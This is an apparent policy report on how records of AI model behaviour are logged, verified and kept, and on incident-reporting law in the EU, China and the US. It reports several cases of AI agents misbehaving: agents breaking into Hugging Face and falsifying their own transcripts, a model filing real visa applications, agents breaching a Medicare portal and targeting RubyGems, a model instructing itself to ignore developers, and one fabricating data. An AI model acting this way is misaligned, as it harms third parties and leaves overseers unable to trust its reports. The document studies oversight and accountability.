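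Their recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some developers' contracts may forbid logging it. In the Hugging Face inquiry, leaving it out would have removed the best evidence of why the agents attacked.

### Commitments

A commitment uses a hash to divide the evidence between two parties. When a request arrives, the provider generates a long random number, called a salt, and computes

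c = H(salt ‖ text).

The provider keeps a salted hash of the text, gives the salt to the customer and deletes the text. If the customer later produces the salt and the text, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the one the provider kept. A match proves that the text is the one the provider processed.

The salt, like the secret key for hashed email addresses, stops anyone from finding a short text by hashing every possibility. The provider also has to compute the hash itself from the text it processes, because a dishonest customer could otherwise supply the hash of a harmless message it never sent.

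A commitment can't restore deleted text. If the customer loses the conversation, the hash shows only that one existed. The customer needs an exact copy, because the hash would change if software altered even the quotation marks. If each message has its own commitment, a user can reveal one message and keep the rest private. The user could also leave out messages that give the revealed one context, but the provider's list of hashes would show how many are missing.

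### Why an unaltered log can still be false

A hash can show that an entry has not changed since the software wrote it, but not that the entry was true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by making aider, a coding agent, keep false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it invented a sentence. Its hash chain verified all 28 records.

Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. In 19 of 28 runs, the widely used SWE-agent saved records that omitted tool calls the model had made. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework's own software.

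Zhao gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail gateway, a server that all outgoing mail must pass through, recorded four. Zhao proves, under a simple model, that an agent's own records can never establish that all its actions followed a policy, because the records look the same whether there was no violation or the agent left one out.

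An agent's log therefore needs a second record that the agent and its software cannot write to. Dai and colleagues kept one between the agent's software and the model. By comparing the two records, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. With a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. The best AI model that read only the agent's record caught about half of the alterations it was given, and could catch more only by raising many more false alarms. The problem has also occurred outside experiments, when the agents in the Hugging Face case falsified parts of their own transcripts.

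A second record that copies all the text can create a second privacy problem. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to settle the question. The mail gateway, for example, could store the recipient, the time and a hash of each attachment. The company that runs the model is also well placed to keep a second record, since every call passes through its servers. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the model provider's stored copies matched the outside record exactly. A provider that kept only a salted hash of each call could still help expose a missing or altered message.

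### Three cases

The techniques preserve different kinds of evidence, so their value depends on what went wrong. Consider these three cases:

- **A private conversation.** A man talks to a chatbot about his depression for four months. It gradually persuades him to stop taking his medication, and he ends up in hospital.
- **Misuse across many accounts.** A fraud group uses 600 accounts to write parts of a phishing campaign. Each account sends two requests, and most of them look harmless.
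- **Damaged systems.** A company's agent deletes its customer database overnight.

| Technique | Private conversation | Many accounts | Damaged systems | Status for AI logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Shows when he used the chatbot, not what it told him | Can link accounts through timing and payment details | Shows which commands ran, if it includes their details | In use |
| Pseudonymous identifiers | Connect four months of chats | Fail if each account looks like a different person | Add little | In use |
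| Redaction | Keeps most of the advice, but may remove personal details that explain it | May remove details the accounts share | May remove the database's name | In use |
| Risk-tiered retention | Works if a classifier flagged the chats | Keeps a few examples | Misses commands that look routine | In use |
| Model-written summaries | Lose the individual case | Can reveal the pattern | Lose the individual case | In use |
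| Customer-held log | Works if he kept a copy | Leaves the evidence with the suspects | Works well | Phased rollout |
| Commitment | Proves that his copy is genuine | Adds little | Proves that the company's copy is genuine | Prototype |
| Split keys | Keep the text available | Make a broad search slow | Keep the text available | Proposed |
| Secure hardware | Could detect dangerous advice without a human reader | Could search every account without a human reader | Could show that nobody modified the recorder | Proposed |
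| Hash chain with an outside copy | Reveals later changes | Reveals later changes | Reveals later changes | In use for cloud logs; prototypes for agents |
| Independent second record | Can show that messages are missing | Adds little | Reveals actions missing from the agent's log | Research tests |

The damaged database is the easiest case because the company is the victim and has good reason to keep its logs. The database server can supply a second record, and most of the evidence concerns commands rather than people's private lives. The company still needs to store the hashes where neither the agent nor the company's administrators can change them.

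In the phishing case, a classifier that flagged only 1% of the requests would catch about 12 of the 1,200. That may be enough to start an investigation, but the provider would keep only those 12 beyond the ordinary retention period. To understand the campaign, investigators would have to search the other accounts before that period ended. Clio could point them to the right group of conversations, and account metadata could help separate the criminals from other users with similar requests.

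The private conversation is the hardest case because the evidence is in the wording and in how the advice changed over four months. A summary or a list of times would not show whether the chatbot told the man to stop his medication or urged him to see a doctor. A commitment can show that he has not edited the conversation if he still has it, but it is almost useless if he deleted the conversation out of embarrassment before realising it had harmed him. A copy under split keys would survive, but only because the provider had kept something he asked it to delete.

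## Legal duties to keep logs and documentation

Companies mostly choose whether to use these techniques, because few laws require anyone to record what an AI model did. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed duties, but those about logs cover only high-risk systems and don't apply until December 2027. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I), or because of what people use it for (Annex III). Annex III covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Paying invoices is not one of them, so the Act would not require anyone to log what the bookkeeper's agent did, even if the firm were in the EU.

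### What a high-risk system must be able to record

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their whole lifetime. This is a rule about design, so it binds the provider. The log must capture events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that let the provider and the deployer monitor the system in use.

The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares passers-by with a police database. The log must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It must therefore include the picture behind a false match, but it need not include the picture of someone in the database whom the system missed.

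For other high-risk systems, Article 12 does not mention prompts, outputs, model versions or reasoning traces. The maker of a tool that screens job applicants could argue that it must log events such as "application 4,127 scored 61 at 10:02", but not the applicant's CV. A regulator could reply that nobody can identify a risk of discrimination from a score alone. The regulator seems to have the better argument, but no court can settle the question before the duty applies.

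A technical standard could settle much of this sooner. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the law once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have drafted a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. But when the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, it cited delays to standards as one reason. That June, the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification and on how companies in a supply chain share responsibility, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

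### Six months for logs, ten years for documents

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them longer if the system's purpose requires it, though neither article gives a method for working out the right period. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the minimum. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law requires.

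Providers must keep technical documentation much longer than logs. They have to write it before release and keep it up to date, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Decoded*. Under Article 18, they must then keep it available to the authorities for ten years after release, along with their quality-management documents, their declaration that the system complies and any decisions by outside assessors. An investigator looking into a mistake seven months later might therefore find a full account of how the provider tested the system but no record of how the system treated a particular person.

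The provider must keep the documents for ten years after the system's release, so a hospital that uses a system for twelve years could still be using it after that duty ends. Article 18 requires each member state to decide how the documents will stay available if the provider goes bankrupt, but neither article on logs has a similar rule.

### Logs "under their control"

Providers and deployers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". This condition makes sense because a company can't keep logs it never had. But the articles don't define "control", and which logs each party must keep depends on its meaning.

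Suppose a vendor sells its applicant-screening tool outright, and an employer runs it on its own server. The employer has the logs and must keep them, while the vendor has no duty to keep logs that stay on a customer's machine. If the tool has the same fault at 30 companies, the vendor has to ask each of them for evidence.

If the vendor runs the tool on rented cloud servers instead, it can probably read, export and delete the logs. That seems to count as control, even though the cloud company owns the disks. If the employer can also export the logs, both the vendor and the employer must keep them.

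The model behind the screening tool may run on another company's servers, and the vendor doesn't control that company's log of prompts and answers. A company that only supplies the model is normally neither the provider nor the deployer of the tool, so the six-month duties don't apply to it. It can delete its log after 30 days or keep none. Article 25 requires the vendor and the supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The vendor could ask for log retention in that agreement, but the Act doesn't set a period for it.

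An employer that runs the tool offline has the same duty to keep logs as any other deployer, though nobody else has a copy to check them against. Someone who uses AI only for private purposes is not a deployer under the Act and has no such duty.

The log articles apply to logs a company already controls and don't explicitly require it to obtain any, so a company might try to avoid the duty by arranging never to control the logs. However, Article 12 requires a log that supports the deployer's monitoring, and Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor. A tool whose logs neither the vendor nor the employer could read would probably break these rules. The vendor and employer could still comply by keeping only a log of scores, while a supplier holds the full text and soon deletes it.

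#### Orders to preserve records

The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, lets the AI Office order a company to keep all data and documents the office considers necessary for checking compliance. A company that ignores the order can be fined.

With some exceptions, this power covers AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. It would not cover a screening tool that an independent vendor built on another company's model. National authorities supervise such tools.

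An order to preserve logs can't recover logs that have already been deleted. When a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a suspected violation, the office has up to four months to reply whether it will act. It can move faster and can act before opening a formal investigation, but a developer that keeps logs for 30 days could delete the relevant ones long before the deadline.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

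The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, including the log duties and the ten-year documentation duty, to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I. Until then, a provider or deployer can delete its logs without breaking these articles, though another law may prohibit this.

Many systems will stay exempt after those dates. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus, one lawfully sold unit exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A vendor that sells its first copy of a screening tool in November 2027 could therefore sell the same tool for years without the log duties. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on August 2, 2030.

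Software makers update their products often, so many will lose the exemption. But the exemption gives them a reason to avoid redesigns, including ones that would improve logging.

### Documents for general-purpose models

Separate duties cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. These duties have applied since August 2025, though models released earlier have until August 2027 to comply. Article 53 requires the developer to document the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and to give this documentation to the authorities on request. The developer must also give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its abilities and limitations. Finally, it must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

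None of these duties involves logging what users do. Article 53 sets no retention period for the documents, but signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models agree to keep old versions for ten years.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the public summary. A model qualifies only if its developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. A downloadable model with a restrictive licence does not qualify.

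Charging for the model can also end the exemption. Under the Commission's guidelines, collecting personal data in exchange for access counts as charging unless the developer uses the data only for security and makes no commercial gain from it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A developer that collects names and email addresses to warn users about a fault should therefore not use them for marketing.

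The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵. The most powerful open models must therefore have full documentation, but a smaller one may have none even if it has millions of users.

A developer of an exempt model may still owe information to companies that use it in high-risk systems. Article 25 exempts open-source tools and components from its duty to make a written agreement, but not general-purpose models. The Omnibus also made breaches of this duty subject to fines. It is hard to see how a developer could make such agreements with thousands of anonymous downloaders. A licence that came with the necessary information might serve as the agreement, but the Act does not specify whether it would.

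### When someone who changes a model takes over the duties

According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to the law firm Freshfields.

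Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near this. A common estimate of training compute is

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. If an employer fine-tunes the model on 40,000 old job applications of 2,500 tokens each, the fine-tuning takes an estimated 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The employer would have to do about 50,000 times as much training to become the model's provider.

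The threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it is based on computing power, not risk. Someone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model with very little computing power and publish the result without taking on any of Article 53's documentation duties.

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system regardless of how much computing it uses. Article 25 makes it the provider if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Freshfields gives the example of a company that puts a general chatbot to a specific high-risk use. That company takes on the duties to build in logging and to keep the logs and documentation, even if it does no training.

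The original provider must help the new one by supplying documentation, warning it about known faults and giving it technical access. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many companies will presumably add that sentence to their terms, since doing so has no downside for them. The new provider would then have to document the system even though the original provider has no duty to explain it.

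### China

China's main log rule is in the Cybersecurity Law, which applies to networks in general. The law requires network operators to record the state of their networks and any security incidents, and to keep the related logs for at least six months. A company that hosts a model for customers is clearly an operator, but its network logs may show only when a user connected, without recording the prompt.

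Two sets of binding Chinese rules add duties for AI services. The 2022 provisions on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, images and sound, require providers to verify users' real identities and keep network logs. An investigator in China may therefore be able to link an account to a name, while one elsewhere would find only an email address. Under the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, a provider that discovers a user breaking the law with its service must respond (for instance, by suspending the account), keep records and report the case. The measures set no retention period for those records. They also forbid providers from illegally keeping inputs and usage records that could identify the user.

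The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies that only use a model internally, or foreign companies that run a Chinese open-weight model for customers abroad. A Chinese developer may therefore have to keep records about the users of its own chatbot, but not about people who run the same model from downloaded files.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance. Its third version appeared in September 2026, two years after the first. Such guidance can influence later standards and what officials expect of companies, but the enforceable six-month minimum comes from the law, and companies that follow the framework still have to meet it.

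### The United States

The United States has no general federal law that requires companies to log how people use AI models. An industry's older record-keeping rules still apply when it uses AI. Private employers covered by federal discrimination law, for instance, must keep job applications for one year, or until the end of the case if someone files a charge. Brokers must keep their business communications for at least three years, including any that a model wrote.

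In the case of the patient who asked about ibuprofen, federal health privacy rules require her clinic to have a way to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. The rules don't specify how long the clinic must keep those activity logs. They do require it to keep policies and other required documentation for at least six years, but a chatbot's full prompt probably doesn't count as such documentation.

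A lawsuit can create a duty to keep records even where no retention law does. Companies that reasonably expect to be sued must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records, and federal courts can penalise those that lose them by failing to do so. If the patient's lawyer writes to the clinic and its software company early, both should stop deleting records automatically. AWS would generally have no such duty unless it expected to become a party or received a court demand, so the lawyer may also need to act quickly to preserve its records.

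NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends documentation and monitoring but is voluntary. A contract can make it binding on a supplier, and a lawyer might use it to show what a careful company would have done.

California has stricter rules. Since October 2025, its employment regulations have required employers to keep applications and data from automated decision systems for four years, eight times the EU's minimum for logs. Because the rule covers data, an employer would struggle to argue that keeping a score without its inputs is enough. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety documents. If they remove sensitive passages before publication, they must keep the full text for five years. The law does not require them to keep users' conversations.

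### The duties compared

| Duty | Who must comply | Minimum period | Hosted model | Resold model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: build logging into a high-risk system | System's provider | System's lifetime | Applies | A reseller that puts its own name on the system can become the provider | Applies to whoever builds the high-risk system |
| EU: keep the system's logs | Provider and deployer, for logs under their control | 6 months | Applies to either or both | Does not bind a company that only supplies the model | Usually applies to whoever runs the system |
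| EU: keep the system's technical documentation | System's provider | 10 years from release | Applies | As for logging | Applies to whoever builds the system |
| EU: document a general-purpose model | Model's provider | None in Article 53 | Applies | Stays with the developer | Exempt if open-source and without systemic risk |
| China: keep network logs | Network operators | 6 months | Applies to the host | Applies to each operator in the chain | Does not make the developer log other people's copies |
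| US: keep job applications | Employers covered by federal discrimination law | 1 year | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| California: keep automated decision data | Employers | 4 years | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| California: keep full versions of redacted safety documents | Developers of the largest models | 5 years | Applies | Stays with the developer | Applies |

The EU's high-risk duties in the table start on the postponed dates. The employment rules apply equally in all three columns because they bind the employer, no matter how it gets the model.

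### A worked case: screening job applicants

Suppose a Belgian logistics company downloads the 70-billion-parameter model described above and fine-tunes it on its 40,000 past job applications. In January 2028 it starts using the model on its own servers to rank applicants. On March 3 the model gives a warehouse manager a low score, and the company rejects her. In October, a former employee tells her that the tool marks people down for career breaks.

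*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act lists the analysis and filtering of job applications as a high-risk use. The company that builds the high-risk system is responsible for its compliance, not the developer of the model inside it. The logistics company built its own tool and put it into service under its own name, so it is both provider and deployer. It used far too little computing power to become the model's provider too.

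As deployer, the company must tell applicants that it uses the system, so the manager could have asked about her score in March. By October, the six-month minimum for keeping her log entry has passed. The company may lawfully have deleted the log unless the tool's purpose called for a longer period. She could reasonably argue that it did, because the system affects people's careers. Belgian employment law might also require more. The technical documentation must still exist, and it should show whether the company tested the tool for bias before using it.

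If the company had started in November 2027, the Act would not have required the log unless the design changed significantly after the duties began. Retraining the model in February 2028 to rank people differently might count as such a change. The company would be unwise to rely on the exemption, because a regulator could later decide that it didn't apply, and the company could not recreate the missing logs.

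A log's contents matter as much as how long it is kept. Punzi and colleagues describe a typical screening process in which software extracts facts from the CV, scores the applicant and produces a shortlist, and a person makes the final decision. If the software misread a date and recorded a five-year gap that the applicant never had, a log with only the final score would not show the error. The company needs to keep the extracted facts with the original CV, the instructions to the model and the name of the person who rejected the applicant.

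It should also keep the fine-tuned weights. They aren't on Article 18's list of documents, but an expert with the weights and the CV could rerun the application with the career break removed. Storing the weights would cost less than $7 a month at the price used earlier. The developer of the original model has no record of her case, and if its model is exempt as open-source, it may not have written any technical documentation either.

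A pattern of discrimination takes more data to detect than a single mistake. Suppose 2,000 people apply each year, half of them women, and the tool shortlists 10% of the men and 8% of the women. Six months of logs would cover 500 men and 500 women, with 50 men and 40 women shortlisted. Chance alone typically shifts a difference like this by about 1.8 percentage points, so a two-point gap proves little. Over the four years of records that California requires, the typical shift falls to about 0.6 points, and the same gap would be strong evidence that the tool treats men and women differently. For this test, the company would only need to keep each applicant's sex, score and result, without names or CVs.

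## Incident reports when the developer is not the first to know

The warehouse manager in Belgium learned of the screening tool's fault from a former employee. Neither the log nor the ten years of documentation would have alerted anyone. Someone has to notice a harm, link it to an AI system, find an office or company that will take a report, and supply enough evidence for the recipient to act.

### From harm to report

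Even companies that run the model themselves often learn of problems from people. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, in which people reported 38.3% of production incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Bad advice is probably harder for a monitor to catch than a server failure, because a system giving bad advice appears to be working normally.

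The victim may have a record of the event without knowing that an AI model was involved. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them, and the report of the episode came from Anthropic. An official could easily mistake an incomplete application for one that a person had abandoned halfway.

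Even a developer that knows what happened can send the report to the wrong place. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI waited a month before telling the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

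The last step, evidence, can fail because the developer and the people reporting the incident each have only part of it. In September 2026, independent security researchers reported that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

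The steps fail in different ways in each channel:

| Step | Developer hosts the model | Model resold or built into software | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the harm | Classifiers miss it, and the user may not complain | The app maker hears of it, if anyone does | Only the victim may notice |
| Link it to an AI system | The developer can search its log until it deletes it | The user may not know whose model is inside | The victim may not know that AI was involved |
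| Find a recipient | The developer is the obvious one | The app maker may not pass the complaint on | There may be no company to tell |
| Supply evidence | The developer has the text, the victim has the damage | Several companies have pieces | The culprit may have all of it |

### Duties in the European Union

Article 73 of the AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk system report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

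- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did. It has at most two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most other cases. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. A provider that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to another firm, Latham & Watkins. In practice, these duties start on the same postponed dates as the other high-risk rules.

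Article 26 also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. If the deployer can't reach the provider, as might happen when an employer's vendor has gone bankrupt, it must make the Article 73 report itself.

The Belgian logistics company is both provider and deployer, so it would have to report itself. Unlawful discrimination breaches obligations that protect fundamental rights, so if the company accepted in October that its tool had probably discriminated against the manager, it would have at most 15 days to report it. The company could also decide not to investigate thoroughly, and by then it may have lawfully deleted the log containing evidence that would contradict it.

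#### General-purpose models

A separate duty covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, whatever people use them for. Article 55 requires the developer to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The duty took effect in August 2025, but the EU could not enforce it until August 2, 2026. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

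The voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Its signatories agree to send a first report within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

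The Code also sets out what the developer has to reconstruct, including the dates, the victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. The developer must also analyse the root cause, which takes more than billing records because the analysis has to describe the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed.

Suppose the patient who asked about ibuprofen lived in the EU and her clinic's app was not a high-risk system. Her internal bleeding would be serious harm to health, and Anthropic would have to report it if it knew. But Anthropic has no record of her question, and the AI Act doesn't oblige the clinic or its software company to tell Anthropic, so the 15-day reporting period might never begin.

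To reduce this problem, the Code requires signatories to look outside their own logs. They are to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and downstream companies how to report incidents. This could catch a case that made the news, but it would probably miss a patient whose doctor attributed the bleeding to her medication.

### Duties in the United States

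SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, applies to frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* sets out the four events that count:

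1. someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
3. the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
4. a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke this

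A California Assembly analysis summarises catastrophic risks as ones that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final law also counts serious injuries towards the 50.

The report can be short. The developer gives the date, explains why the incident qualifies, describes it in plain words and notes whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could write this without consulting logs, but would need them for the Code's root cause analysis.

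SB 53 requires only the developer to report incidents, even when someone else runs the model. If a Californian hospital used downloaded weights and a patient died after the developer lost control of the model, the developer would have to report the death, but only after discovering it. The law firm O'Melveny notes that members of the public can report through the same state office, so the hospital could still report voluntarily.

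New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. As amended in 2026, the act uses California's definition instead of its earlier threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also creates an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, with the same deadline and start date.

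No federal law generally requires AI companies to report dangerous model behaviour. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that other rules cover some cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that investors would consider it material. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. Neither rule would cover an AI agent that broke into a server and found nothing of value.

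The White House's AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then asked a senior defence official, Emil Michael, to design a process for these disclosures, according to Hoefer. Two federal agencies and NIST also published voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training.

### What happens to the evidence

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient | Evidence after the incident |
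|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Provider; deployer if it can't reach the provider | 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authority | No changes that could hide the cause before telling the authority |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developer | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Code signatories keep what they gathered for 5 years |
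| California | Frontier developer | 15 days, or 24 hours | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | No specific rule |
| New York, from 2027 | Frontier developer | 72 hours | DIGIT | No specific rule |

Article 73 requires the provider to investigate after reporting. The provider must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. This duty can conflict with fixing the fault quickly. If the vendor of a screening tool rewrites the system prompt on the day of the complaint, the change protects the next applicant but makes the old behaviour harder to reproduce. The vendor can first save a dated copy of the old prompt, which takes a few minutes.

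The Code's five-year rule covers the information that a signatory gathers about an incident, but it does not stop the ordinary deletion of logs that nobody has looked at yet. With a 30-day log and a 15-day reporting deadline, a developer could learn of the harm on day 20, delete the conversation on day 30, and still report on time on day 35. With the 60-day average delay assumed earlier, the reporting deadline falls after the deletion date in 44% of the cases where the log still exists when someone notices the harm. A rule that froze the relevant records on the day the developer learned of the harm would fix this with little added burden.

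### The Hugging Face incident as a legal test

The intrusion at Hugging Face was serious, but it injured nobody. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the law's four triggers for a report are easy to rule out because they require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk.

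The fourth trigger, deception of the developer, is less clear. Agents had falsified parts of their transcripts during an evaluation of hacking skills that was not designed to provoke deception. A lawyer could argue that they were trying to evade monitoring. OpenAI could answer that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors use, and that nothing the agents did came close to a catastrophe. The outside investigators published their finding about the falsified transcripts 16 days after Snow spoke. Whether an incident meets this trigger can therefore depend on records that only the developer has when the deadline passes.

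State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting the law into practice, likewise concludes that California will have to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

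#### Why OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI did notify the AI Office, probably because Article 55 sets no minimum number of deaths and the European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The guidance isn't binding, however, and Fischer and Presta note that the hack arguably falls outside the Act's own definition of a serious incident, since it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property.

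Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One source of doubt is the definition of harm. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises another, which is whether the Act covers models that escape from testing at all.

The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. A few of the agents at Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI already sold. If all of them had run on the unreleased model, OpenAI would have had a better argument that it did not have to report the incident. It would be odd for a victim's protection to depend on whether the model used in the break-in was already for sale.

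The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. By November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

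OpenAI did not file a formal report about RubyGems or about a German-language website that its agents had used as a message board. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. That is plausible, but OpenAI also says it couldn't confirm the worst allegation about RubyGems. A developer with incomplete records can honestly fail to establish that an incident was serious, so poor logging may reduce what it has to report.

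### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of misbehaviour by its models. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. According to *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), complex cases, especially those involving third parties, take longer and have no fixed limit.

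The framework includes many events that no law would cover. In one of the six cases, a model searched public code repositories for exposed passwords to online services, then made up earnings data when it couldn't get what it needed. In another, an unreleased model wrote instructions to itself in its own summaries to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Neither case hurt anyone, but both are useful warnings to other developers.

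Publishing within six days of a decision doesn't help if the company takes months to notice or decide. One of the six cases included an upload from October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it. Security and legal obligations can also delay the details. Cases with a victim at another company are the most likely to need outside help, but they are on the track without a deadline.

OpenAI also settles disputes over publication internally. An employee who wants to publish but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership, which has the most to lose from bad news. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company acted voluntarily because the industry had no common disclosure standard. The framework works best for behaviour that staff can see. If an agent misbehaves inside a bank that uses OpenAI's model through Bedrock, OpenAI's employees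 are unlikely to know there is anything to flag.

### Public databases and confidential reports

Public databases of AI incidents seldom contain logs. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches reputable news media, while the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository also accept reports from the public. A typical entry is therefore based on what a victim told a journalist and how the company responded. It might record that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but it usually omits the exact model version, the system prompt and the text the model read.

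The databases also define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses, the OECD's definition requires actual harm, and AIAAIC's requires the event to have become public. Someone comparing their totals might mistake a difference in definitions for a trend.

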